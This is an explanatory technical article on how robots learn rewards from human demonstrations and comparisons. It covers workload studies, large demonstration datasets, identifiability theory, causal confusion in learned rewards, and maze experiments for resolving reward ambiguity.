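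In a final test, a Franka arm carried a knife through a kitchen, past a stove and a box representing a cat. The researchers fixed the true reward in advance, and the robot learned entirely in simulation before the real arm moved. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the knife still passed substantially closer to it after ten queries chosen by the standard method than with the new method. When the demonstrations had neglected the direction in which the knife pointed, even random queries worked about as well as those chosen by either method. The stored trajectories varied so much in direction that almost any pair was informative, so choosing queries carefully mattered less than it would if informative pairs were rare.

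### What the workload ratings compare

*Asking Smarter Questions* also tests whether comparisons take less effort than demonstrations. After each condition, participants in both studies filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that averages six ratings, including mental demand, physical demand and frustration, into a score from 0 to 100. The researchers compared the scores of people who answered queries with explanations to those of people in the earlier study who gave demonstrations after the robot named a feature.

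| Rating | Comparisons | Hand-guided demonstrations | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | 0.002 |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 | 0.205 |
| Overall, without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | 0.658 |

The earlier paper's figure of 25.6 for the same demonstrations comes from a statistical model that takes the order of the conditions into account.

One group pushed a robot arm around and the other clicked buttons, so the large difference in physical demand is unsurprising. It accounts for about two thirds of the difference in overall workload. Without it, the two groups' ratings are close.

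That doesn't prove the mental effort was the same. Each group had only 12 people, and no one was in both, so differences in how people used the scale could easily hide a real difference or create a false one. From the reported statistics, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in overall workload runs from about 4 points in favour of demonstrations to about 18 in favour of comparisons.

The explanations affected workload about as much as the type of feedback did. Without explanations, the workload of answering queries averaged 24.7 with the ordinary belief and 25.1 with the edited one, slightly more than demonstrating with an explanation. With explanations, the averages fell to 17.6 and 17.2. A designer who switched from demonstrations to comparisons but left out the explanations might not reduce the overall workload.

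The sessions also contained different amounts of teaching. Excluding practice, each rating covers six demonstrations or 20 comparisons. In the earlier study, a demonstration with the feature named took 16.6 seconds on average, so six took about 100 seconds, not counting the time between them. Twenty comparisons would take the same time if people watched both trajectories and chose between them in five seconds. The later study doesn't report answer times.

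The researchers also did not compare how well the robot had learned by the end of each kind of session. An easier session may not reduce the owner's total effort if more sessions are needed. The ratings therefore support only the narrow claim that answering queries on a screen spares people the physical work of guiding an arm. They provide little evidence about demonstrations given with a joystick or keyboard. With the keyboard-steered Fetch arm, replacing most of the demonstrations with comparisons did not make teaching significantly easier.

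The effort of demonstrating also depends on whether the robot learns and asks for examples during the teaching. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In one, people who gave all their demonstrations before the robot began learning repeated themselves, took longer and reported a higher mental workload than people whose robot learned as they went and requested particular examples. A robot can therefore make demonstrating easier without replacing demonstrations with comparisons. Dallas and colleagues also point out that answering queries after a demonstration adds work.

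### Thousands of hours with robots

An owner spends a couple of minutes giving six demonstrations. Demonstrations have a reputation for taking a lot of work partly because robotics companies and laboratories collect so many of them to train general models that can handle many objects and tasks. These models are usually trained to copy the recorded actions, without learning a reward function.

For the DROID dataset (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024), 50 people at 13 institutions used virtual-reality controllers to steer 18 identical robot arms. In 12 months they recorded 76,000 successful demonstrations in 564 scenes, a total of 350 hours. About 16,000 other attempts failed.

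That is an average of about 17 seconds per demonstration and seven hours per person. At the US minimum wage, 350 hours would cost about \$2,500, so demonstrating time can't have been the main expense. Before recording in a new scene, collectors had to wheel in the robot, position and calibrate the cameras, and list the possible tasks. Khazatsky and colleagues name hardware, human labour and the difficulty of taking robots out of the laboratory as the obstacles.

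Comparisons would still require most of that effort if people judged a real arm in 564 kitchens and offices, because somebody would have to take it there. The variety of situations adds more effort than the kind of answer people give. Comparisons take much less effort only when people can judge recordings or simulations, as they did in the coffee study.

Collections made with robots have grown since then. AgiBot (2025) used 100 robots to record over a million trajectories, totalling 2,976 hours. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) combines nine open datasets, some of them simulated, into just over 11,000 hours of data. According to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*, the largest open dataset of robots performing tasks has 3,500 hours.

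Operating the robots is also tiring. A researcher in Beijing told Chen, in *Take Ten-Thousand*, that operators often had fatigue and joint pain after hours of slow, repetitive movements, and that a set of equipment could cost hundreds of thousands of yuan. Equipment can now be much cheaper, and the complete two-armed setup described in *MolmoAct2* (2026) costs under \$6,000. But a cheap robot still needs an operator, and *Single-Controller Teleoperation and Multimodal Dataset Generation for a Mobile Manipulator* (2026) warns that an unintuitive interface slows collection and lowers data quality.

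### Cheaper recordings without a robot

The largest collections of 2025 and 2026 avoid much of this effort by recording people as they work with their own hands. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, a post from November 2025, reports that the company had 270,000 hours of recordings and was adding more than 10,000 a week. At that rate, it would take six hours to collect as many hours of recordings as DROID contains. Generalist's *GEN-1*, from April 2026, reports a total of over half a million hours. The company trains its base model only on data from low-cost devices that people wear, then adds about an hour of robot data for each task.

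Others have done the same. Xiaomi trained a model on more than 100,000 hours of recordings made without a robot. City News Service's *Shanghai's Maniformer Surpasses 1 Million Hours of Physical AI Data* reports that a Shanghai company has passed a million hours using wearable devices, of which it has delivered over 20,000. NVIDIA has a collection of the same size, which pairs video from the wearer's viewpoint with tracking of the head and hands. O'Shei (2026) reports in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* that the company has released a tenth of it. The companies supplied these totals themselves, and an hour of someone folding laundry is not equivalent to an hour of a robot doing it. But the totals weaken the general argument that demonstrations are too expensive to collect.

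Whether large sets of demonstrations weaken the case for comparisons depends on what the robot still has to learn. A robot can learn how to carry a cup from a million hours of strangers carrying cups, but not how far from the laptop its owner wants the coffee. Generalist acknowledges that what counts as success is ultimately up to the user and includes what the robot should not do. Someone still has to supply that information, and the effort that matters is the few minutes the owner spends on it.

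Wearable devices might also make those minutes easier, though none of these studies tested this. An owner wearing a camera could demonstrate by carrying the mug across the table instead of pushing a robot arm, and the one significant advantage of comparisons in the workload ratings might then shrink or disappear.

A wearable camera would create new difficulties, because a human arm and a robot arm can't make all the same movements. O'Shei notes that video of hands lacks the joint forces, touch signals and motor limits of any particular robot. For reward learning, this makes it harder to say which other trajectories the person could have chosen. The camera also wouldn't make the person more attentive. It would record the mug passing the laptop at a different distance every morning, and the robot would still have to ask whether that distance matters.

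## What demonstrations and comparisons each leave undetermined

If the owner never attends to the laptop, recording more mornings will not fill that gap in the robot's knowledge, though more data does fill other gaps. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which gaps remain for each kind of data. Its results assume unlimited data and people who behave exactly as the robot's model predicts, so they give an upper limit on what any learning method can achieve.

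One way to find what demonstrations and comparisons leave undetermined is to look for changes to the reward function that wouldn't alter the data. If people would give the same demonstrations and the same answers to comparisons after such a change, the robot can't distinguish the changed reward from the original.

### Three moves between a gate and a door

A small example shows how the kinds of data differ. A delivery robot can be in three states: at the gate, on the lawn or at the door. It starts at the gate, and the trip ends at the door. Taking the pavement straight to the door has a reward of −3. Stepping onto the lawn has a reward of −1, and so does going from the lawn to the door, so the lawn route totals −2 and is better by one point.

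The table shows whether unlimited data would reveal each of three changes to this reward. The compared clips can be any length, from a single move to a whole trip, and $\beta$ is 1 for the people who err.

| Change to the reward | Demonstrations without errors | Noisily rational demonstrations | Comparisons without errors | Noisily rational comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement is −30 instead of −3 | Hidden | Revealed | Hidden | Revealed |
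| The lawn moves are −0.5 and −1.5 instead of −1 each | Hidden | Hidden | Revealed | Revealed |
| Going from the door back to the lawn, impossible here, is worth +100 | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

A demonstrator who never errs crosses the lawn under every version of the reward. These demonstrations reveal which actions are best and nothing else. In general, a changed reward $R'$ fits them as well as the original $R$ if there is a number $\Psi(s)$ for each state such that

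$$\mathbb{E}\big[R'(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

with equality exactly when $a$ was one of the best actions under $R$. Here $s'$ is the state that follows and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which is 1 in the garden. $\Psi(s)$ acts as the new value of being in state $s$. It can be any number, and every inferior action can be slightly worse than the best one or disastrously worse. States that the demonstrator never visits leave even more freedom.

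A noisily rational demonstrator takes the lawn 73% of the time when it is better by one point, and practically always when the pavement is worth −30. The robot can therefore learn how much better one route is than the other. It can't learn how the −2 is divided between the two lawn moves, because anyone who makes the first move goes on to make the second. Moving reward between steps in this way is *potential shaping*, the technique Müller and Kudenko used to guide their robot.

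Comparisons without errors have a different limitation, because they reveal only the order of the clips' rewards, not their sizes. Someone who compares the two lawn moves directly will call them equal if both rewards are −1, and will prefer the first if the rewards are −0.5 and −1.5. But comparisons cannot distinguish a pavement reward of −3 from one of −30, because the pavement clip is the worst either way. They also cannot detect a doubling of every reward.

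Noisily rational comparisons between clips of any length determine every reward except those of impossible moves. But if people see only complete trips from the gate, their comparisons again don't show how the reward is split between the two lawn moves.

### Why mistakes carry information

It seems odd that a robot could learn more from people who make mistakes. The explanation is that, in the noisily rational model, the frequency of mistakes depends on how much is at stake. If someone picks the better of two clips with probability $p$, the model can be solved for the difference in reward:

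$$R(\xi_1) - R(\xi_2) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The robot can tell a difference of one point from a difference of three by how often a person picks the worse clip. Someone who never errs picks the better clip every time in both cases, so their choices don't show how large the difference is.

This works only if mistakes become rarer as the difference in reward between the clips grows. Suppose the owner's only mistakes are slips of the finger, which affect one answer in ten whatever the clips show. With $\beta = 1$, the robot will then calculate a difference of 2.2 points for every pair. In the garden, it would put one lawn move 2.2 points above the whole lawn route, the whole lawn route 2.2 above the pavement, and one lawn move 2.2 above the pavement, though the first two differences add up to 4.4. With enough data, the robot could notice this inconsistency and conclude that its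 model of errors is wrong, but it still wouldn't know the true differences. Skalse and colleagues point out that their result for noisy comparisons relies heavily on the exact form of the errors, and that human demonstrations also rarely fit the models exactly.

The robot also needs to know $\beta$. Since $\beta$ multiplies the reward in the choice formula, a careful owner with mild preferences gives the same answers as a careless owner with strong ones. Confusing these two owners does no harm, because doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best.

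"Unlimited data" is also a demanding condition. Using one question alone, the robot would need about 840 independent answers to measure a 73% preference to within three percentage points. A real owner would not give that many independent answers, because they would remember their previous answer or stop answering.

### Staying in the garden and leaving it

If the robot never leaves this garden, the hidden changes don't matter, because it crosses the lawn under all of them. Skalse and colleagues find that in any fixed environment, unlimited data from either kind of demonstration, or from noisily rational comparisons, is enough to find the best behaviour.

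Even comparisons without errors can leave the best choice undetermined when outcomes depend on chance. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. The gamble is better than the safe option if the win is worth 11, because it averages +0.5, but worse if the win is worth 9, because it averages −0.5. People who compare the outcomes will rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the robot can't tell whether to gamble. It could find out by asking them to compare the gamble itself with the safe option.

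More of the remaining ambiguity matters when the robot moves to a new environment. In a garden with a longer lawn, crossing the grass might score −5. The pavement, at −3, would then be the better route, but a robot that had inferred −30 for the pavement would still cross the lawn. If the next house has a door that opens back onto the grass, a robot with the +100 reward might keep going in and out and never finish a delivery. Potential shaping remains harmless in both places because it cancels out over each trip.

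A subtler problem arises when an action can have several outcomes. Suppose the −1 for stepping onto the lawn is an average. Nine times in ten the robot stays on firm ground, worth 0, and one time in ten it gets stuck in mud for a while, worth −10. Demonstrators choose whether to step onto the lawn but not whether they get stuck, so their choices depend only on the average. A reward of −2 for firm ground and +8 for getting stuck has the same average and fits the demonstrations equally well. In a wetter garden, where the robot gets stuck half the time, the true average falls to −5, but the average under the wrong reward rises to +3, so a robot using that reward steps onto the lawn.

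Skalse and colleagues prove a strong version of this. If an action's outcomes have different probabilities in the old and new environments, a reward that fits all the demonstrations can give that action any average value in the new one. The proof assumes that the reward can depend on where the robot ends up, as it does in the mud example.

Comparisons have an advantage here because a clip shows what happened. If a person prefers a clip of the robot on firm ground to one of it stuck in mud, that single comparison is enough to rule out the reward that favours mud. But this doesn't help with outcomes that no clip shows.

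These proofs allow any reward function. A robot with a few fixed features has far less room for error, since one weight on grass applies in every garden and can't produce a bonus for leaving by the door. But even with fixed features, an estimate that works well in one place may work badly in another. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, consider a mobile robot whose user cares equally about short paths and smooth ones. Two estimates, weighting the features 40–60 and 60–40, are equally far from the user's true weighting. In one layout, the path chosen by the 40–60 estimate falls 0.08 short of the best possible reward, and the path chosen by the 60–40 estimate falls 0.52 short. In a second layout, the 40–60 estimate's path falls 0.17 short and the 60–40 estimate's path achieves the best possible reward.

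They then drew 100 random sets of weights for each of three planning problems and treated every set as a possible estimate of every other. An estimate's scores in a training layout and a test layout had an average correlation of 0.44 for the mobile robot, 0.48 for the driving simulation that Sadigh and colleagues used, and 0.80 for an arm serving drinks. These weights were random, and a good learning algorithm would probably choose better ones. These correlations are still evidence that a reward can score very well where it was learned and much worse elsewhere. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments to reduce this ambiguity.

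### Clips of equal length

Skalse and colleagues' favourable result for noisy comparisons assumes that people can compare clips of different lengths, such as a single move with a whole trip, or even with an empty clip. In practice, researchers usually show clips of equal length, and Knox and colleagues show that such comparisons can't reveal a change in the reward that can reverse the robot's behaviour.

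Subtracting two points from every move in the original garden lowers the pavement to −5 and each lawn move to −3. The lawn route then totals −6, so the pavement becomes the better route. But the difference between any two moves stays the same. The pavement is still two points worse than a lawn move, so a noisily rational person comparing one move with another gives the same answers with the same frequencies. The robot can't tell from these comparisons which route to take, however many it collects.

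This happens because one route has more moves than the other. If every trip has the same number of moves, adding a constant to the reward for each move doesn't change how the trips rank. That may partly explain why researchers often force their simulated tasks to run for a fixed time. When Knox and colleagues let trips end early without correcting for the problem, robots using this model performed catastrophically. In the garden, one error-free answer from a person comparing whole trips of different lengths would settle the matter.

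### Reward collected or quality of decisions

All of this assumes that people judge a clip by the reward collected in it. In the notation of Knox and colleagues, the probability that someone prefers clip $\sigma_1$ to clip $\sigma_2$ is then

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_{\sigma_1} r - \sum_{\sigma_2} r\Big)$$

where $\text{logistic}(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. This is the usual formula for comparisons with $\beta = 1$. They call the sum the *partial return*, and they doubt that people use it. Imagine a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall that ends just before the crash, and another of a car that escapes the wall with a scrape. The first clip collects more reward, since nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

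They propose that people judge a clip by its *regret*, meaning how far the decisions in it fall short of the best possible ones. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most reward the robot can expect from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the most it can expect if it starts with action $a$. Then

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\big(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1)\big)$$

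If nothing depends on chance, a clip's regret is the value of its starting state, minus the reward collected, minus the value of its final state. In the original garden, the pavement clip has a regret of 1 and the first lawn move has a regret of 0. Someone who judges by regret therefore prefers the lawn clip 73% of the time, while someone who judges by partial return prefers it 88% of the time. Subtracting two points per move swaps the regrets, so the person who judges by regret now prefers the pavement clip 73% of the time. The other person still prefers the lawn clip 88% of the time.

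Knox and colleagues prove the general case. If people judge by regret and compare every possible pair of clips of a given length many times, the robot can identify the best behaviour, even if people never make mistakes. This works because the best actions have zero regret and all others have more, so the clips that people rank highest contain all the best actions and no others.

However, this makes the comparisons more like demonstrations, because someone who judges by regret has already worked out what the robot should do in this garden and answers accordingly. In Skalse and colleagues' catalogue, the quantities behind regret leave the same changes to the reward undetected as noisily rational demonstrations do. On the muddy lawn, for example, a clip of the robot getting stuck and a clip of it staying on firm ground involve the same decision and so have the same regret. People who judge strictly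 by regret would call them equal, so when the robot moved to a wetter garden, it would lose the advantage that comparisons had over demonstrations.

### Which model fits people better

To find out how people judge clips, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. A van earned 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. It also lost a little for each move and gained a little for each coin, with all amounts shown as dollars. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

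Regret predicted people's answers better than partial return did. Its average penalty on answers held back for testing was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing (lower is better). These penalties correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people gave. Both models did only modestly better than guessing, although answers of "same" raise the penalty for both. Among pairs with the same difference in reward collected, people also tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed, which partial return can't explain.

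Using regret also helped the robot learn from few answers. With roughly 18 to 90 training comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model, and with 180 or more, both always did. But Knox and colleagues had added a second batch of pairs solely to help the partial-return model. Without that batch, the behaviour it learned was worse than moving at random. For that model, the choice of pairs therefore mattered at least as much as the number of answers.

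The players knew the reward, and the researchers designed the game to make bad moves easy to see, though the best move often wasn't. People may find regret harder to judge in tasks they can't perform. People watching Hopper attempt a backflip don't know the best sequence of joint forces, so they may only be able to judge how the clip looks. Using regret also takes more computation, because the robot has to estimate the best possible behaviour under every reward it considers.

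### Teaching people to answer as the robot assumes

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit the model, rather than the reverse, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the general name for this kind of training.) They used the same sort of delivery game and tested three interventions, each with one version meant to move answers toward the partial return model and another toward the regret model.

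Showing people each clip's partial return or regret made their answers fit the model based on that quantity more closely (p < 0.01 for both). A real robot couldn't show people these figures, because they come from the true reward it is trying to learn. Training people to calculate either quantity had the same effect (p < 0.01 for both). When the researchers trained people in the delivery game and then questioned them about a spaceship game, only the training in partial return carried over. They suspect that calculating regret in an unfamiliar game was too tiring.

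The easiest intervention was to reword the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly towards partial return (p < 0.05). Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect on agreement with regret. The training and wording groups had only nine or ten people each, so the study could easily have missed small effects.

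More accurate answers did not always produce a better reward. People trained to judge by partial return followed that model much more closely than the control group, yet the robot learned worse behaviour from their answers. The researchers attribute this to the ambiguity partial return leaves. In the garden, likewise, even perfectly accurate comparisons of single moves by partial return would not determine which route the robot should take.

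Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that a robot could deliberately collect both kinds of answer. It can learn from comparisons of outcomes that winning a lottery is better than losing, and from comparisons of decisions that buying the ticket was a mistake. The delivery robot could ask about outcomes to learn that mud is bad, and about decisions to learn whether the short cut is worth the risk.

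### Rewards that predict answers and feed the back of the head

With finite data, a robot can go wrong before it reaches the theoretical limits. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to learn a reward from 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm reaches for a target; in Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth; and in Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm. A program that used the true reward answered the comparisons without errors. The researchers then trained a robot on each learned reward and another on the true one.

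| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

All three learned rewards gave the failing robot a higher score than the successful one, so poor training of the robot doesn't explain the failures.

In most of the recorded runs of the Feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, and runs in which it moved further forward tended to do better. The network learned to reward moving forward instead of getting close to the mouth. The two rules nearly always agree on the recorded runs, but the robot trained on the learned reward moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In Reacher, faster arms had scored slightly better in the recordings, and the robot folded its arm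 and spun.

Tien and colleagues call this *causal confusion*, which means relying on something that accompanies success in the data but doesn't cause it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) compares it to a video-game agent that learns to run to the right because the coin it should collect has always been there.

The number of comparisons, 52,326, is misleading because the researchers made them all by pairing up just 324 runs. These runs came from a skilled robot with varying amounts of random movement mixed in, and the test comparisons came from 60 more runs of the same kind. High accuracy on the test comparisons shows that the network could rank runs like those it had seen, but the robot then reached states during its training that appeared in none of those runs.

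Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved performance on Reacher. It didn't help on Feeding, because the network was misusing a relevant input, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. Withholding relevant inputs was worse. When the network couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%.

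Mistakes in the answers did not help either. Tien and colleagues also simulated people who erred exactly as the choice formula predicts, and in theory their answers reveal more about the reward than perfect ones do. About 3% of the answers were wrong, and robots trained on these answers behaved much worse than those trained on perfect ones, although the networks predicted test comparisons at least as well. One likely reason is that each pair received only one answer, so the network could not measure how often mistakes occurred for any one pair.

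A few well-chosen comparisons could have corrected the Feeding reward. If one run stops at the mouth and another continues behind the head, a reward for closeness scores the first run higher and a reward for moving forward scores the second higher. More pairs of runs that all stop short of the mouth would not help tell these rewards apart. In general, an answer given without error separates two candidate rewards only if they rank the two options differently. When answers are noisy, they can also separate rewards that agree on the ranking but differ on how much better one option is, provided the robot models people's errors correctly.

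Comparisons can include the decisive pair of runs, since a robot can show a run that no competent demonstrator would produce. But a person or a rule for choosing questions still has to select that pair, and a network that already predicts 97.6% of the answers gives little sign that the pair is missing. Continuing to ask for comparisons during training, as Christiano and colleagues did with their Atari agents, would eventually include it, but only after the robot had started missing the mouth.

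## Maze experiments: why one environment cannot settle a reward

If someone had moved the chair in the Feeding task to the left, a demonstrator would have brought the spoon to the left, and a reward for moving forward would no longer have fitted the demonstration. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) studied how much a learner can find out about a reward by changing the surroundings like this and watching again. One of their examples is a psychologist who rebuilds a mouse's maze to find out what the mouse wants.

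### A reward on the way to another

The first maze is a grid in which an agent can step in four directions or stay where it is. The agent takes a shortest path from any square to a square called x and stays there. It may like only x, or it may also like a square called y, though less than x, and pass through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. The agent would behave the same way from every starting point in either case, so watching it for longer does not show which explanation is right.

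Moving the walls gives more information about the reward. In a second maze, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding as well as x. In a third, the agent prefers y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least 11 steps away, which shows roughly how their rewards compare. If the agent discounts each later step by a factor of 0.8, and no other square is rewarding, then staying at y is the better choice only if y is worth at least $0.8^7$, or 21%, of what x is worth.

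### Which rewards fit the behaviour

Ng and Russell worked out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* exactly which rewards make a given behaviour the best one. As Amin and Singh state the result, $R$ lists the reward of each state, $P_\pi$ gives the probabilities of moving between states under the observed behaviour, and $P_a$ gives them for an agent that takes action $a$. The behaviour is optimal if and only if, for every action $a$,

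$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

The term $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the value of each state if behaviour continues as observed. The condition therefore requires that departing once from the observed behaviour, in any state, would not lead to states with a higher expected value. Each inequality is linear in $R$, so the rewards that fit form a region with flat sides. Behaviour in another environment adds inequalities, and the rewards that fit both environments lie where the two regions overlap.

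A corridor of three squares shows how little the inequalities can narrow down a reward. The agent starts at one end, walks through the middle square, y, and stays at the far end, x. Suppose the start has a reward of 0, x has a reward of 10 and the discount factor is 0.8. This path is then consistent with any reward at y from −40 to 10. Below −40, crossing y to reach x would not be worthwhile, and above 10, the agent would stop at y.

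If we put a wall between y and x and the agent still steps onto y, then y is worth at least 0. Suppose we then rebuild the corridor so that y is one step to the left of the start and x is five steps to the right. If the agent goes left and stays at y, then y is worth at least $0.8^4 \times 10$, or about 4.1. Three walks have narrowed the range of possible values for y from 50 points to about six. A hundred walks along the original corridor would not have narrowed it.

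### Ambiguity that never matters

Some ambiguity remains no matter how many environments are used. If the rewards of four states are 1, 2, 3 and 4, an agent behaves the same way in every environment as it would if they were 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh call this *representational unidentifiability* and argue that it is as harmless as the choice between dollars and cents. They use *experimental unidentifiability* for ambiguity that another environment could remove.

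Adding a constant to the reward mattered in the garden because trips ended at the door and one route took more moves. The agents in these mazes never finish, so they collect the constant at every step whatever they do, and it doesn't change which behavior is best.

A reward of zero everywhere also fits any behaviour in any environment, because an indifferent agent might do anything, including walking to x every time. Amin and Singh therefore require a learner to find the right reward only when the agent is not indifferent.

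### An experimenter who can build anything

Suppose the experimenter can decide where every action leads from every state. Amin and Singh give a method that then determines the reward as closely as anyone likes, up to the harmless changes. It has two stages:

1. To find the best state, pair the states off. In each state of a pair, one action stays put and the other moves to its partner, so the agent's choice shows which of the two it prefers. One environment can test all the pairs at once and eliminate half the states. The same procedure finds the worst state.
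2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha$. An agent that is indifferent at $\alpha = 0.3$ values the state at 70% of the way from worst to best. The experimenter finds that point for each state by repeatedly halving the range of possible values of $\alpha$.

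With $d$ states and a permitted error of $\epsilon$, the number of environments needed grows only as $\log(d/\epsilon)$. For 100 states and an error of 1% of the range, it takes seven environments to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven more to locate the rest, or 21 in total.

The agent has two options in each state and picks one, so this demonstration is effectively a comparison query that the agent answers by acting. Each choice therefore gives at most one bit of information, like the answer to any other comparison. The method assumes that the experimenter sees all of the nearly 900 choices in the 21 environments, but a person who starts in one state and makes one choice reveals only one of them.

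The gambles also work only if people judge risks by their average outcome. If a cautious person will give up a state worth 0.4 only for at least an even chance of the best one, the method will record that state as worth 0.5.

### Choosing among the mazes available

In practice, experimenters can move walls and furniture but cannot make a step in one corner of a room lead to the opposite corner. Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule for choosing among the environments that can be built. For each available environment, the learner works out the least informative behaviour it might see. It then picks the environment where that behaviour would rule out the largest volume of candidate rewards.

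They prove that the greedy rule is nearly as good as planning the whole series in advance. If the best plan is certain to rule out a volume $V$ of candidate rewards with $n$ environments, the greedy rule comes within $\epsilon$ of that volume with $n \ln(V/\epsilon)$ environments. To come within 1% of what the best plan achieves with five environments, it needs about 23. The proof assumes that agents never err, and it uses the fact that an observation rules out at least as many candidates early in a series as it would later.

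The experiments tested the rule on simulated agents in 10 by 10 grids. One random square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The learner could add walls. Its error was the largest mistake it made about any square's reward.

The single-maze test covered 100 random mazes with ten settings of a standard method. Even the best combination had an error above 5, whereas guessing 5 for every square would have given an error of exactly 5. After 25 mazes, the greedy rule had an error of 0.27, while the better of two ways of choosing mazes at random had an error of 0.97. The greedy rule had reached that level after 16 mazes. The difference matters because an error of 0.97 is almost enough to miss a square worth 1 altogether, whereas an error of 0.27 is not.

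The greedy rule did this even though it picked each maze from only ten random candidates. But the learner again saw what the agent would do from all 100 squares, or 2,500 decisions over 25 mazes, which is more than anyone would demonstrate for a household robot.

### Learning from mistakes in ordinary use

A robot could also learn on the job instead of in special environments, using each occasion when its behaviour surprises its owner. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) compares the two approaches. It splits the reward into a known part that belongs to the task, such as parking the car, and an unknown part that the person brings to every task, such as courtesy to other drivers. A car given only the known part might park perfectly but block in the cars next to it.

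If the learner picks the tasks, it can give every state an option to leave for a reference state worth zero, then adjust the known rewards until the person is indifferent between staying and leaving. If the unknown rewards are between −1 and 1, seven complete demonstrations determine all of them to within 0.01, however many states there are.

If someone else picks the tasks, the robot proposes how to behave, and the person demonstrates only when the proposal falls short by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$. The robot keeps an ellipsoid of candidate rewards and acts on the one at its centre. Each correction cuts the ellipsoid through the centre, and the robot then draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half. With $d$ unknown rewards, the number of mistakes is at most

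$$2d(d+1)\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\epsilon}$$

With a tolerance of 0.1, that allows about 1,100 mistakes for ten unknown rewards and about 121,000 for 100. These limits hold even for the worst possible series of tasks, and a typical series should lead to far fewer mistakes. But Amin and colleagues prove that for any method, the number of mistakes in the worst case must grow at least as fast as $d \log(1/\epsilon)$.

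This robot may never learn the reward. If every task is the same, one demonstration is enough for it to behave well, and the remaining ambiguity causes no trouble until the task changes. The designer can either ask for demonstrations in unusual environments beforehand or accept mistakes when the robot encounters them. Accepting mistakes is reasonable if the robot might take a slow route, but much less so if its first mistake could injure someone. It also requires the owner to keep checking the robot's work.

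The researchers also recommend that when the robot makes a mistake partway through a task, the person demonstrate from that point. A demonstration from the beginning might never reach the situation that caused the mistake.

### Two people in slightly different places

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that environments do not have to be strange to be informative, provided the robot has enough data. Their experts are noisily rational, and the robot knows exactly how often they take each action. From one expert with behaviour $\pi$, the robot can infer only that the reward has the form

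$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

where $T$ gives the probabilities of where each action leads, $\lambda$ sets how random the expert is, and $v$ can be any list of numbers, one for each state. A second expert with the same reward in a different environment gives another formula of this kind, with its own list. Since both formulas must give the same reward, setting them equal produces a system of linear equations for the two lists. If the equations leave only one constant free, they determine the reward except for a constant.

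In a grid of 100 squares, two experts were enough to settle the reward when one's moves went to a random neighbouring square 20% of the time and the other's 40% of the time. Two experts were also enough when they shared the same grid and differed only in how much they discounted the future. Both results depend on people erring exactly as the model predicts. The robot also needs an accurate model of each environment, since small errors in the estimated probabilities can make the equations seem to determine more than they do.

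When part of the environment changes regardless of what anyone does, as the weather does, no number of experts is enough to determine the reward. An expert who gets a bonus on windy days behaves the same as one who doesn't, because neither can affect the wind. For the same reason, the robot does not need to know about the bonus. In a grid with wind from four directions, Rolland and colleagues found that the robot could learn enough from four experts who had faced different winds to behave optimally under any other pattern of wind, although the reward remained undetermined. Their general rule is that what the robot has learned carries over to a new environment exactly when watching another expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward.

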